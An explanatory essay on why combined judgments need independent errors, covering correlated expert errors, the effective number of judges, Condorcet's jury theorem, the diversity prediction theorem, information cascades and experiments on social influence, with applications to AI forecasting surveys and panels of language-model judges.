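# Keeping judgments independent in AI expert surveys and multi-model aggregation

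## Why a combined judgment needs independent errors

People facing an uncertain question often ask several judges and combine their answers, averaging numbers or taking the majority of votes. A judge here is anyone or anything that gives an answer, such as a doctor, a forecaster, or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text). When some judges guess too high and others too low, their errors offset each other, so the average tends to be closer to the truth than a typical judge's answer. This only works if the judges' errors differ. Judgments are independent when their errors are unrelated, so that knowing how far off one judge was doesn't help you predict how far off another was.

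Work on AI relies on several kinds of combined judgment. In expert surveys, researchers or forecasters estimate when machines will reach some level of ability, or how likely machines are to cause a catastrophe, and the survey reports a median or an average. An ensemble is a set of models, or of runs of one model, whose answers a program combines. In multi-agent debate, models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The mathematics of pooling is much older than these methods and applies to both people and models.

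### Two ways to lose independence

When a panel estimates the year in which some event will happen, its members can lose their independence by seeing one another's answers. A forecaster who hears a respected colleague say 2035 may move their own estimate toward 2035, so any error in the colleague's estimate then affects both answers. Members who never communicate can also make similar errors, because they have read the same reports, learned the same methods or, if they are models, trained on the same text.

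A secret ballot keeps voters from influencing one another, but their errors can still be correlated because their votes have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it as a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent as soon as they do not affect one another. Voters may share the same witness statements, the same concepts and methods, and even the same heat or noise in the room. If a witness lies convincingly, one juror's error makes it more likely that the others erred too.

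Experts are more exposed to this than most people, since similar training is part of what makes them experts. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a model of how the second route works. Each expert sees a set of cues (pieces of evidence) and estimates by taking their weighted average, plus some random noise. The correlation between two experts rises with the number of cues, the similarity of the weights and, above all, the correlation among the cues. Suppose there are five cues, each correlated 0.6 with every other. One expert puts 70% of the weight on the first two, another puts 70% on the last two, and neither adds any noise. In this model their estimates still correlate at about 0.93, because the cues are so correlated that weighting them differently changes the estimates little.

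Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* forecast the magazine's yearly number of advertising pages from the same five figures. The forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies they list found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between experts in medicine, economic modelling and sports forecasting.

Numbers like these need some care, because competent experts' estimates of the same quantities will be correlated even if their errors are unrelated. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, gives the example of volcanologists, whose forecasts of an eruption's volume in cubic metres will all be large and whose forecasts of the lava dome's weekly growth in metres will all be small. The correlation that matters for pooling is between the experts' errors, measured against the true values.

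### Shared and private error

To put a size on the loss, split each error in two. Let n judges estimate the same quantity, and let judge i miss the truth by

e_i = s + u_i

where s is a shared error, the same for the whole panel, and u_i is a private error, unrelated to s and to everyone else's private error. Write S and P for the standard deviations of the two parts, roughly their typical sizes over many questions of the same kind. The variance of a quantity is its standard deviation squared, and the variances of unrelated quantities add, so one judge's error has variance σ² = S² + P². Any two judges have only s in common. The correlation between their errors is therefore

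ρ = S² / (S² + P²)

which runs from 0, when all error is private, to 1, when every judge makes the same mistake.

Now take the average of the n answers. The shared error appears in every one of them, so averaging leaves it untouched. The private errors partly cancel, and their contribution to the variance falls from P² to P²/n. The error of the average thus has variance S² + P²/n. Since S² equals ρσ² and P² equals (1 − ρ)σ², this is the same as

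σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

A panel of m fully independent judges, each as accurate as these, would have an average with variance σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges, the number of independent judges who would be as informative as the actual panel:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two independent judges.

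Suppose one hundred forecasters estimate the year of some event, and their errors have a shared part with a standard deviation of 3 years and a private part with a standard deviation of 6 years. Each forecaster's error variance is then σ² = 9 + 36 = 45, which gives a typical error of 6.7 years, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ = 9/45 = 0.2. The average of all one hundred is only as accurate as the average of 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent forecasters, close to the ceiling of 1/ρ = 5.

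| Forecasters | Typical error of the average, ρ = 0.2 (years) | Effective number | Typical error if independent (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.71 | 1.0 | 6.71 |
| 5 | 4.02 | 2.8 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 3.55 | 3.6 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 3.06 | 4.8 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 3.01 | 5.0 | 0.21 |

Going from ten forecasters to a thousand removes about half a year of error. Adding more cannot bring the error of the average below 3 years, because every answer shares that much error. This shared error doesn't show in the spread of the answers. They scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of about 6 years, so the textbook margin for an average of a hundred answers is 6/√100, or 0.6 years, which is about a fifth of the real error.

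Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this limit for sources whose errors jointly follow a normal distribution, and wrote that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can deliver "tend to be remarkably low". Their result concerns the information in the panel, so the limit holds however the judgments are combined. When all judges are equally accurate and equally correlated, no other weighting does better than a plain average. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained geometrically why one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

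The same arithmetic helps decide whom to add to a panel. Broomell and Budescu recount a result by the psychologist Robin Hogarth on how closely a group's average tracks the truth. He found that the correlation among members matters as much as their individual accuracy, and that a newcomer who lowers the average correlation can help more than the most accurate candidate available. Researchers now apply the formula to language models that grade other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that nine such judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses the 1/ρ ceiling to justify a panel of three. *SynthAVE* (2026) equates 21 judges to 2.6 independent votes, though that panel still beat each of its members.

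The formula can understate the error of the average because a correlation coefficient measures how each judge's errors vary around that judge's own mean, so it misses a constant lean. If all hundred forecasters also lean 4 years too early, ρ stays at 0.2 and n_eff at 4.8, but the typical miss of their average rises from 3.1 to about 5 years. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, accounts for this lean by writing the expected squared error of a crowd as the sum of three terms: the squared bias, the average variance divided by n, and the average covariance (the part of the errors that moves together) times (n − 1)/n. The last two add up to the variance derived above. The constant lean and the shared error that changes from question to question are both shared bias, which averaging does not remove.

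The other problem is that the derivation assumes the variance stabilizes as data accumulate. Cooke examined 10,189 expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the running average of their percentage errors never stabilized, because larger and larger errors kept appearing. For such errors, an effective number of judges is at best a rough guide.

### What correlation does to a majority vote

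The result for votes is two centuries older. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that decides between two options by majority. He assumed that each member has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and that members are right or wrong independently. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). Nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time, and twenty-five do so about 98% of the time.

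Suppose instead that the judges share their evidence, and that the evidence is sometimes misleading. On five questions out of six it is sound, and each judge is right 80% of the time. On the sixth it is misleading, and each judge is right only 20% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, as before. But the majority of nine is now right on 82% of questions instead of 90%, and even a panel of a million would be right on only 83%. Voting lowers accuracy on the misleading questions, where a single judge has a one in five chance of being right and the majority of nine has a one in fifty chance.

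The general result behind this example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that a very large group is only as reliable as its evidence. As the group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. Larger groups can still be more reliable than smaller ones if helpful circumstances are common enough relative to misleading ones, but they do not become infallible.

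The philosopher Franz Dietrich pointed out in 2008 that Condorcet's two assumptions are in tension. Holding fixed more of the causes that judges share makes it more believable that their errors are independent, but less believable that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong in every case. Once everything the judges have in common is held fixed, including their evidence, their remaining errors may well be independent. But in some cases the shared evidence is misleading, and in those the judges are more often wrong than right. The cases closest to Condorcet's ideal are those in which each judge gathers fresh evidence, as when several doctors each run their own test on the same patient, provided the tests don't share a flaw.

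When judges differ in skill, adding one can also make the combined judgment worse. A weaker judge adds a vote but lowers the group's average skill, and the loss can outweigh the gain. Neither n_eff nor the simple form of Condorcet's theorem accounts for this, because both assume that all judges are equally skilled.

### The spread of answers and the crowd's error

A different argument for pooling makes no mention of independence at all. Let c be the average of the answers x_1 to x_n, and let θ be the true value. Then

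(c − θ)² = average of (x_i − θ)² − average of (x_i − c)².

The squared error of a crowd's average answer equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Page calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. It follows from writing each member's error as (x_i − c) + (c − θ), where x_i is the member's answer, c is the crowd's average and θ is the true value. Squaring these errors and averaging them over the members gives the identity, because deviations from an average sum to zero and so the cross terms cancel. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that the theorem holds even when the estimates are not independent.

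Suppose four forecasters predict that an event will happen in 2030, 2034, 2044 and 2048, and it happens in 2040. Their squared errors average 54, and the spread of their answers, measured as variance, is 53. Their average forecast, 2039, misses by a year, so the crowd's squared error is 1. A crowd can be just as accurate with much less disagreement, so this example is not a reason to seek disagreement out. Forecasts of 2038, 2039, 2039 and 2040 have the same average and the same crowd error, with a spread of only 0.5. The wide spread in the first group made up for poor individual forecasts, while the second group's forecasts were already close to the right year.

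More spread therefore helps only if average individual error doesn't rise by as much. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the identity guarantees only that the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average squared error of its members. The crowd must be right if every member is exactly right, but a large spread proves only that the members' average squared error is at least as large. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) treats using the identity to argue for diversity in general as a plain mathematical mistake.

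Even the modest guarantee that averaging beats picking one answer at random depends on how one measures error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that it holds, in expectation, for any strictly convex measure, roughly one that penalizes each further unit of error more than the last. The essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* gives an example where averaging does worse. A professor tells the class that everyone has missed in the same direction, and that each student will lose marks equal to the square root of the miss. If two students are off by 1 and by 9, they lose 1 and 3 marks, or 2 on average. If both had handed in their average answer, each would have been off by 5 and lost about 2.2. The essay argues that the diversity prediction theorem is an algebraic identity, true of any set of numbers, and so cannot by itself show that anyone ought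 to defer to a group.

The objection is sound, though squared error is reasonable for many purposes. The objection also helps explain why gains from averaging can be small in practice. If the penalty is the size of the error, averaging helps only when answers fall on both sides of the truth, and a large shared error often puts all of a panel's answers on one side. Cooke scored 40 expert panels by the size of their percentage errors and found that averaging the experts' central estimates did only minimally better than picking an expert at random.

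### Agreement and accuracy

A unanimous panel is persuasive, and it should be if the judges err independently. If nine such judges are each right 70% of the time, they all agree on about 4% of two-option questions and are right on 99.95% of those. If they instead rely on the shared evidence described above, which is sound on five questions in six, they all agree on about 13% of questions but are right on only 83% of those. Dependence makes unanimity both more common and less informative. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time, whereas independence would have implied 0.02%.

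Numerical answers raise the same difficulty. Suppose the hundred forecasters from the earlier example, who have a shared error of 3 years and private errors of 6, all read a thorough and accurate report. Their shared error falls to 2 years and their private errors to 1. The error correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the effective number of judges drops from 4.8 to about 1.2, because the forecasters have all learned the same true information. Yet the typical error of their average falls from 3.1 years to 2.

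If the report had been persuasive but wrong, private errors might also have shrunk to 1 year while the shared error grew to 5. The answers would cluster just as tightly as in the good case, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the answers alone, but the average would typically miss by 5 years.

Taken alone, n_eff is therefore a poor target. It compares a panel with independent judges of the same individual accuracy, so it can fall while the panel improves. It can also rise because the judges are less accurate. In Broomell and Budescu's model, noisier experts are less correlated, so a panel of erratic judges will look more independent than a panel of careful ones. The error of the average, σ²/n_eff, is the right measure for comparing panels because it reflects both accuracy and dependence. Discussion affects both, since people who share their sources become more similar to one another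 but each draws on a wider range of evidence.

Cooke's 40 panels, with 698 experts and 586 questions whose answers later became known, support this. Each expert gave a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and Cooke counted two experts as agreeing when both ranges contained it or both missed it. In panels whose members were generally well calibrated (their ranges contained the true value about as often as they should), the experts who agreed most with the rest tended to be better calibrated. In poorly calibrated panels they tended to be worse calibrated, and across all panels agreement did not predict performance. Cooke also measured the percentile at which the true value fell in each expert's stated distribution, and the average correlation between two experts on the same panel was 0.39. By the formula, ten experts would then be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones,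 though this is only approximate because the correlations are between percentiles and not between errors in the original units.

Cooke could calculate such a figure because the true values were available. Estimating an error correlation takes many questions with known answers, and the error in a forecast can't be measured until the outcome is known. Until then, the case for a panel's independence has to rest on its members' record on earlier questions and on what the organisers know about how each member reached an answer.

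## How watching earlier choices starts an information cascade

Suppose the members of a group hold separate evidence, so their errors would be independent if they answered in private. Instead, they answer in turn, and each hears all the earlier answers. Economists showed in 1992 that the later members may do best to ignore their own evidence and copy the earlier answers. A run of such choices is called an information cascade. The group can settle on a wrong answer even though its members together hold ample evidence for the right one and none of them is careless or anxious to fit in.

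Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred diners all start out knowing that there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each also has a private signal, a piece of evidence that only that diner has seen, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one diner whose signal favours A arrives first and goes in. The second diner infers that the first one's signal favoured A. Her own favours B, so the two cancel, and she falls back on the 51% and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her signal, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same is true of each later diner, so all hundred end up at A.

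If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after that. Her choice was best for her, but it hid what she knew from the people behind her. Banerjee calls this harm to others the herd externality.

### Two options, step by step

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, analyzed a choice between two options that are equally likely to be right. Each person receives a private signal, a or b, which points to the right option two times in three, independently of everyone else's. People choose in turn and see all earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. Anyone who finds the two options equally likely follows their own signal.

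The signal a is twice as likely when A is right as when B is right. Each a signal therefore doubles the odds that A is right and each b signal halves them, so only the difference between the number of a signals and the number of b signals matters.

The first person follows their own signal, so everyone else can infer it from the choice. The second person chooses the same option if their signal agrees. If it disagrees, the odds return to even and the tie rule makes them follow their own signal, so their choice reveals their signal in either case. When the first two choices differ, the third person starts from even odds, as the first person did.

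When the first two people both choose A, the third knows that both saw an a signal. Even if the third person's own signal is b, there is still one more a than b, which makes the odds 2 to 1 on A, so they choose A whichever signal they see. The fourth person realises this and learns nothing from the third choice. They have the same two a signals plus their own, so they also choose A, as does everyone after them. A lead of two for either option starts a cascade, and nothing within the model can end it.

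To find how often the cascade is wrong, take people in pairs, starting from a level count. Both signals are right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. With probability 4/9 they split, and the next pair starts afresh. The probability w of ending in a wrong cascade therefore satisfies

w = 1/9 + (4/9)w,

which gives w = 1/5. The wait is short: after ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is under 2%. On average only 3.6 people reveal their signals before one starts.

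If 25 people with such signals voted in private, their majority would be wrong about 4% of the time. If they chose in turn, seeing the earlier choices, it would be wrong 20% of the time, and so would the majority of a million people. Five private voters would be wrong 21% of the time, so even a very long sequence is barely more reliable than five private votes. Everyone in the cascade gives the same answer, so their errors are identical and the extra voters add no information.

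If each signal is right with probability p and people follow their own signal in a tie, the chance of a wrong cascade is (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²). Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people settle ties by tossing a coin, which makes a wrong cascade more likely. The second person then sometimes copies the first against their own signal, so two matching choices are weaker evidence, but they still start a cascade. When signals are right two times in three, the coin-toss cascade is wrong 2/7 of the time, or 29%, only slightly less often than one person relying on their own signal (33%).

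| Signal accuracy | One person wrong | Wrong cascade, ties to own signal | Wrong cascade, ties by coin toss | Private majority of 25 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 31% | 37% | 15% |
| 67% | 33% | 20% | 29% | 4% |
| 75% | 25% | 10% | 19% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 6% | under 0.001% |

A better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. Suppose the first person's signal is right 70% of the time and everyone else's is right two-thirds of the time. If the second person gets a conflicting signal, they trust the first person's more and copy their choice, as does everyone after. The whole group is then wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be better for people to choose in reverse order of accuracy, because a well-informed person late in the line is more likely to trust their own signal and can break a cascade. By this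 reasoning, a panel that has to answer aloud should hear from its most expert member last.

Banerjee's full model has a whole range of options, of which exactly one is right. Each person has a signal with probability α, and a signal is correct with probability β. People without a signal copy someone who seems to have had one, and once an option has two supporters, later people usually join them even against their own signals. The probability that nobody ever chooses the right option is

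(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β)),

however large the group. If half the people have signals and half of those signals are correct, this comes to one in three. Had they all chosen in private, about a quarter of them would have found the right option.

### Yes-or-no answers and full probabilities

These results depend on people seeing what others chose without seeing why. If each person in the two-option case also announced their signal, later people could take the third person's b into account even when that person chose A. A long enough run of b signals would then lead later people to choose B, and with enough people the group would settle on the right option.

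A choice between two options also doesn't show how confident someone is. Suppose people in the same sequence instead report the probability that A is right. After an a signal the first person says 67%, and after another a the second says 80%. The third person would choose A in a yes-or-no vote whatever their signal, but here says 89% after an a and 67% after a b, so the fourth person can tell which signal the third received. Each report combines all the signals so far, and the 25th draws on as much information as a private vote of 25 people.

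Banerjee makes the same point with numerical estimates. If people receive noisy measurements and each states a best guess after seeing the earlier guesses, the guesses converge on the true value. Each guess is detailed enough for others to recover the information behind it, so no herd externality arises. Banerjee conjectures that this usually holds when the possible answers are about as rich as the possible signals, and when a small change in the answer changes the payoff only slightly.

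A survey that asks for a probability or a year is therefore somewhat better protected against cascades than a show of hands. The protection depends on people updating correctly and on others knowing that they have. Rounding also weakens it. Once the odds on A reach 64 to 1, one more signal moves the answer to either 97% or 99%, and a respondent who rounds to the nearest 10% says 100% in both cases.

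Reporting full probabilities doesn't make the answers independent either. In the example above, with signals a, a and b, the reports are 67%, 80% and 67%. The last report is correct given all three signals, but the average of the three reports is 71%, because the first signal influenced every report and the third influenced only one. An organiser who collects answers in sequence and then averages them counts early evidence several times. How far people actually move their estimates toward a group's is a separate empirical question.

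### The order of answers

Both 1992 models fix the order in which people choose, so nobody can delay a choice to see what others do. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that if people could wait but waiting put them at a disadvantage, the best-informed person would tend to go first, which is the order that starts a cascade soonest. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) accepts that herds disappear in the basic model when investors can choose how much to invest, not just whether to, but shows that herds return when investors can also choose when to act. Detailed answers are therefore less of a safeguard when people can wait and watch others.

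A survey organiser can remove the order by collecting everyone's answer before showing any. Banerjee proposes a version of this in which the first n people choose without seeing one another's choices, and everyone after them sees all the choices. In the two-option case with n = 25, people later in the line would be wrong at most about 4% of the time instead of 20%. The first 25 would each be wrong a third of the time, and most of them would have done better by watching others. Their lower accuracy hardly matters when the aim is a good combined answer rather than good individual ones.

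### Why cascades break easily

A cascade with a million followers rests on the same few signals as one with three. If people settle ties by following their own signal, a million choices of A reflect only two more a signals than b signals. Suppose a public report then favours B and is as reliable as one private signal. The next person with a b signal now faces even odds and follows that signal, so their choice carries information again. If people settle ties by coin toss, a slightly less reliable report can have the same effect, because one of the two choices that started the cascade may have been a coin toss.

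Occasional public evidence can therefore help a lot. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often the thousandth person would be in a correct cascade if signals are right 75% of the time. The figure is 81% without public evidence, 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and 98% with ten. Once a cascade has begun, new public evidence helps everyone who has yet to choose. But weak evidence released before the first choice can leave some people worse off, because it can make early choices less informative.

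They cite 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village as a possible real case. None planted a new hybrid in 1945, 60% did in 1947, and only 3% did in 1949, after the villagers decided it tasted worse. The pattern fits a cascade that new information broke, but the growers may simply have tried the maize and disliked it.

### Herding to protect a reputation

Herding is any movement of people's judgments toward those of others, and it can happen for reasons other than learning from them. Banerjee contrasts the cascade with a 1990 model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which managers want their employers to think they are capable. Capable managers tend to receive similar signals because those signals reflect the truth, so a manager who agrees with the others looks capable, and one who is wrong alone looks worse than one who is wrong along with others. A manager may therefore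 copy a colleague even when their own evidence favors a different choice.

In a cascade, by contrast, people want only to be right, and they copy because the earlier choices are better evidence than their own signal. The two kinds of herding need different remedies. Anonymity removes much of the reward for agreeing, but it does not prevent a cascade, since people can learn just as well from unsigned answers. Hiding earlier answers prevents a cascade, but an expert whose name will appear beside their forecast can still guess what colleagues will say and stay close to it. New evidence is also less likely to break a reputational herd than a cascade, because the herd's members may already doubt the common answer.

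### Urn experiments

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reports an experiment on the two-option case. One urn held two balls marked a and one marked b, and the other held two marked b and one marked a. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and each participant privately drew a ball from it and put it back. Participants then announced in turn which urn they thought it was, and earned money for being right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early announcements made them possible.

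Later researchers repeated the design many times, and *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments. Many participants had seen the same earlier choices and received the same signal, so Weizsäcker could count how often going against the signal would have been right. When following others was the better choice, participants did so less than half the time. The working-paper version (2008) reports that they earned 53% of what they could have in these situations, little better than guessing. On average, participants went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although doing so gives a better chance of being right whenever those odds exceed 1 to 1.

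In the worked example, the third person holds a b after two A choices and faces odds of exactly 2 to 1. These odds are right at the threshold, so the average participant would hardly be willing to join the cascade. Weizsäcker's web appendix shows that people follow more readily when the earlier choices are unanimous and numerous.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found that the reluctance was real but smaller than Weizsäcker had reported. Weizsäcker had estimated the signals' reliability from the draws that happened to occur, while the participants knew the true figure. The three researchers tested this method on simulated players who, apart from random slips, went against their signals once the signals were more than 50% likely to be wrong. The method put this threshold at 56% or 66%, depending on how often the players slipped.

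The threshold for human participants fell from 68% to 61% when the analysis used the true reliabilities and 30,683 decisions, most of them from the same experiments. When participants should have followed others, they made the better choice 60% of the time, against 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87% of the possible amount. When they should have followed their own signal, they made the better choice 92% of the time and earned 93% of the possible amount. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same researchers observed almost no bias toward people's own signals.

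People copy others, but somewhat less than they should for their own benefit. This helps everyone who chooses after them, because someone who follows their own b signal after two A choices reveals information that a perfectly rational person's choice would not. Real sequences are therefore less likely to stay wrong than those in the model.

### Music downloads and self-correction

Sociologists have studied the same feedback outside the urn setting. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiments, in which visitors to a website could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers assigned each visitor to one of nine separate copies of the site, called worlds. In eight worlds, visitors saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, and in the ninth they saw no counts. Salganik and Watts (2009)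 explain that this multiple-worlds design isolates the effect of social influence on a song's success. With only one world, researchers could not tell whether a song became a hit because of its quality or because of its first few listeners.

Visible download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, so the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The effect was stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of placing them randomly on a grid. Part of the increase may have come from people's habit of trying whatever is at the top of a list.

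For years people took these results as evidence that a lucky early lead lasts. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, shows that an inferior option keeps its lead only if the next person's probability of choosing it is at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose 15% of people would choose it unprompted, but by chance 95% of the early choosers did. If newcomers go halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose it. Once they are as numerous as the early choosers, its share of all choices has fallen to 75%, and 45% of the next group choose it. The inferior option eventually loses its lead even though people continue to be influenced by earlier choices.

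Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier studies and found that the better option was gaining ground in all of them. Even Solomon Asch's conformity experiments fit the pattern. Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after a group of actors had given a plainly wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time when the actors were unanimous, but only 9% of the time when one other person had answered correctly. Most of the studies ended too early to show where the process would settle, so van de Rijt ran a new experiment with longer sequences. The better option eventually dominated in every trial.

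In the Music Lab data, popularity had moved substantially back toward what visitors chose without counts, and was apparently still moving when the experiments ended. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) splits each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compares the song ranking in each half with the ranking in the world without counts, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation rose from the earlier half to the later one in 15 of the 16 worlds with visible counts, on average from 0.63 to 0.77 with the random layout and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the ordered list. In the paper's own version of the experiment, which used language models in place of people, this correction was much less consistent.

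These studies measure quality by what people choose when they cannot see one another's choices. A group that corrects itself by this measure returns to the answer its members would have given independently, including any bias they share. The correction also takes time. The Music Lab worlds had hundreds of visitors each and still ended some way from the independent ranking. An expert panel may have only a dozen members, too few to undo a bad start.

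## How estimates change when people see a group's answers

Many panels avoid cascades by collecting a number from each member before showing the members one another's numbers and letting them revise. Revising can bring each member's answer closer to the truth while moving the average of their answers further from it, so whether it helps depends on whether one measures the accuracy of the individual answers or of their average.

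### Averaging one's own answer with other people's

The statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of such revisions in 1974. Each person's new estimate is a weighted mean of their own answer and everyone else's:

new x_i = w_i1 x_1 + w_i2 x_2 + … + w_in x_n

where w_ij is the weight that person i puts on person j's answer, and each person's weights add up to 1. Now add up the weights that everyone, including j, puts on j's answer, and divide by n. The result, v_j, is j's influence, the share of j's first answer in the new group average. If everyone's influence is 1/n, the average stays where it was. If people keep revising with the same weights, the group usually converges on a single number, which is a weighted mean of the first answers.

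The four forecasters in the earlier example predicted 2030, 2034, 2044 and 2048 for an event that happened in 2040. The table shows where they stand after one round of revision, under different assumptions about whose answers influence them.

| Who moves where | New answers | Average | Crowd's squared error | Spread (variance) | Average individual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has revised yet | 2030, 2034, 2044, 2048 | 2039 | 1 | 53 | 54 |
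| All move halfway to the group average | 2034.5, 2036.5, 2041.5, 2043.5 | 2039 | 1 | 13.25 | 14.25 |
| The others move halfway to 2048 | 2039, 2041, 2046, 2048 | 2043.5 | 12.25 | 13.25 | 25.5 |
| The others move halfway to 2044 | 2037, 2039, 2044, 2046 | 2041.5 | 2.25 | 13.25 | 15.5 |
| The others move halfway to the group average, 2044 stays put | 2034.5, 2036.5, 2044, 2043.5 | 2039.6 | 0.14 | 17.55 | 17.69 |

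When everyone has equal influence, the spread falls to a quarter and the average doesn't move. After four such rounds, all the answers lie between 2038.4 and 2039.6. The true year is now outside that range, although the average is as accurate as it was at the start.

When the others move toward the forecaster who said 2048, that answer gets 62.5% of the weight in the new average. If the first errors were independent and equally large, and influence were unrelated to accuracy, an average with these weights would be only as accurate as a simple average of 2.3 independent forecasters, instead of four. This number is 1/(v_1² + … + v_n²), where v_i is the weight on forecaster i's first answer. Moving toward the most accurate forecaster, who said 2044, also makes the average worse, because the original average was already closer to the truth than any single forecaster. But if that forecaster just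 revises less than the others do, the average improves.

The individual errors fall in every case. Pilgrim and Becker (2024) explain this in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* by applying the Diversity Prediction Theorem before and after the revision. The change in average individual squared error equals the change in the crowd's squared error plus the change in spread. Members therefore improve on average unless the crowd's squared error rises by more than the spread falls. If the others kept following the 2048 forecaster until all four agreed, the crowd's squared error would rise by 63 and the spread would fall by 53, so the members' average squared error would end up 10 higher than at the start.

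### Feedback among students in Zurich

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how people revise their estimates when they see others' answers. In sessions of twelve, 144 students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers and nothing for agreeing with others. On two questions they saw no one else's answers, on two they saw the group's average from the previous round, and on two they saw a chart of all twelve members' answers from every earlier round.

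Most first answers were too low and a few were far too high. Switzerland has 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the arithmetic mean of the students' guesses was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore analysed the logarithms of the answers, which amounts to using the geometric mean. The geometric mean of the density guesses was 132.

Both kinds of feedback greatly reduced the spread of answers but only slightly reduced the group's error. Without feedback, neither changed much. Feedback also left the true value closer to the edge of the group's range. When the twelve answers were sorted by size, the middle range had to extend about one answer further on each side to include the true value. Students who saw others' answers nevertheless became more confident than those who didn't.

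Lorenz and colleagues' data support a narrower claim than their conclusion that even mild social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds. The average did not get worse, but whenever people converge on an average that is slightly off, as the four forecasters did, the truth ends up at the edge of their range. This harms outsiders who take close agreement as a sign of a small error. The students became more accurate, since individual errors must fall on average when the spread shrinks and the group's error doesn't grow. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) cites a later reanalysis of the Zurich data that confirmed this, so some of the students' extra confidence was justified.

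### Equal and unequal networks

Becker also describes a larger experiment, which Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published in 2017. They asked 1,360 people online to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Participants in the network conditions answered once alone and then twice more, each time after seeing the average answer of their neighbours in a network of 40. In decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours. In centralised networks, one randomly chosen participant had far more connections than anyone else. A control group answered three times without seeing any answers.

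In the decentralised networks, the spread of answers fell by 43% and individual errors by 23%. The error of the group's average fell by 10% and that of its median by 12%. In the control group, individual errors fell by only 3% and the group's accuracy didn't change. The centralised networks converged just as much as the decentralised ones, but their averages didn't reliably improve. The average's error fell by 43% when the central person's first answer was on the side that would pull the average toward the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side.

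The average in the decentralised networks improved because people with more accurate first answers revised less, as in the last row of the table. If everyone had revised in the same way, the average would not have changed. Accurate people revised less partly because they tended to be close to their neighbours' average already and had less distance to move. After the researchers allowed for this, the correlation between initial error and size of revision fell from 0.41 to 0.25. Groups in which this pattern was stronger also improved more.

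The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, feedback greatly reduced the spread of estimates, and feedback among equals did not make the average worse. Only the later experiment found that it made the average better. Lorenz and colleagues had 24 groups of twelve in each condition, and Becker's simulations with the Lorenz data indicate that this was too few to detect a gain of that size.

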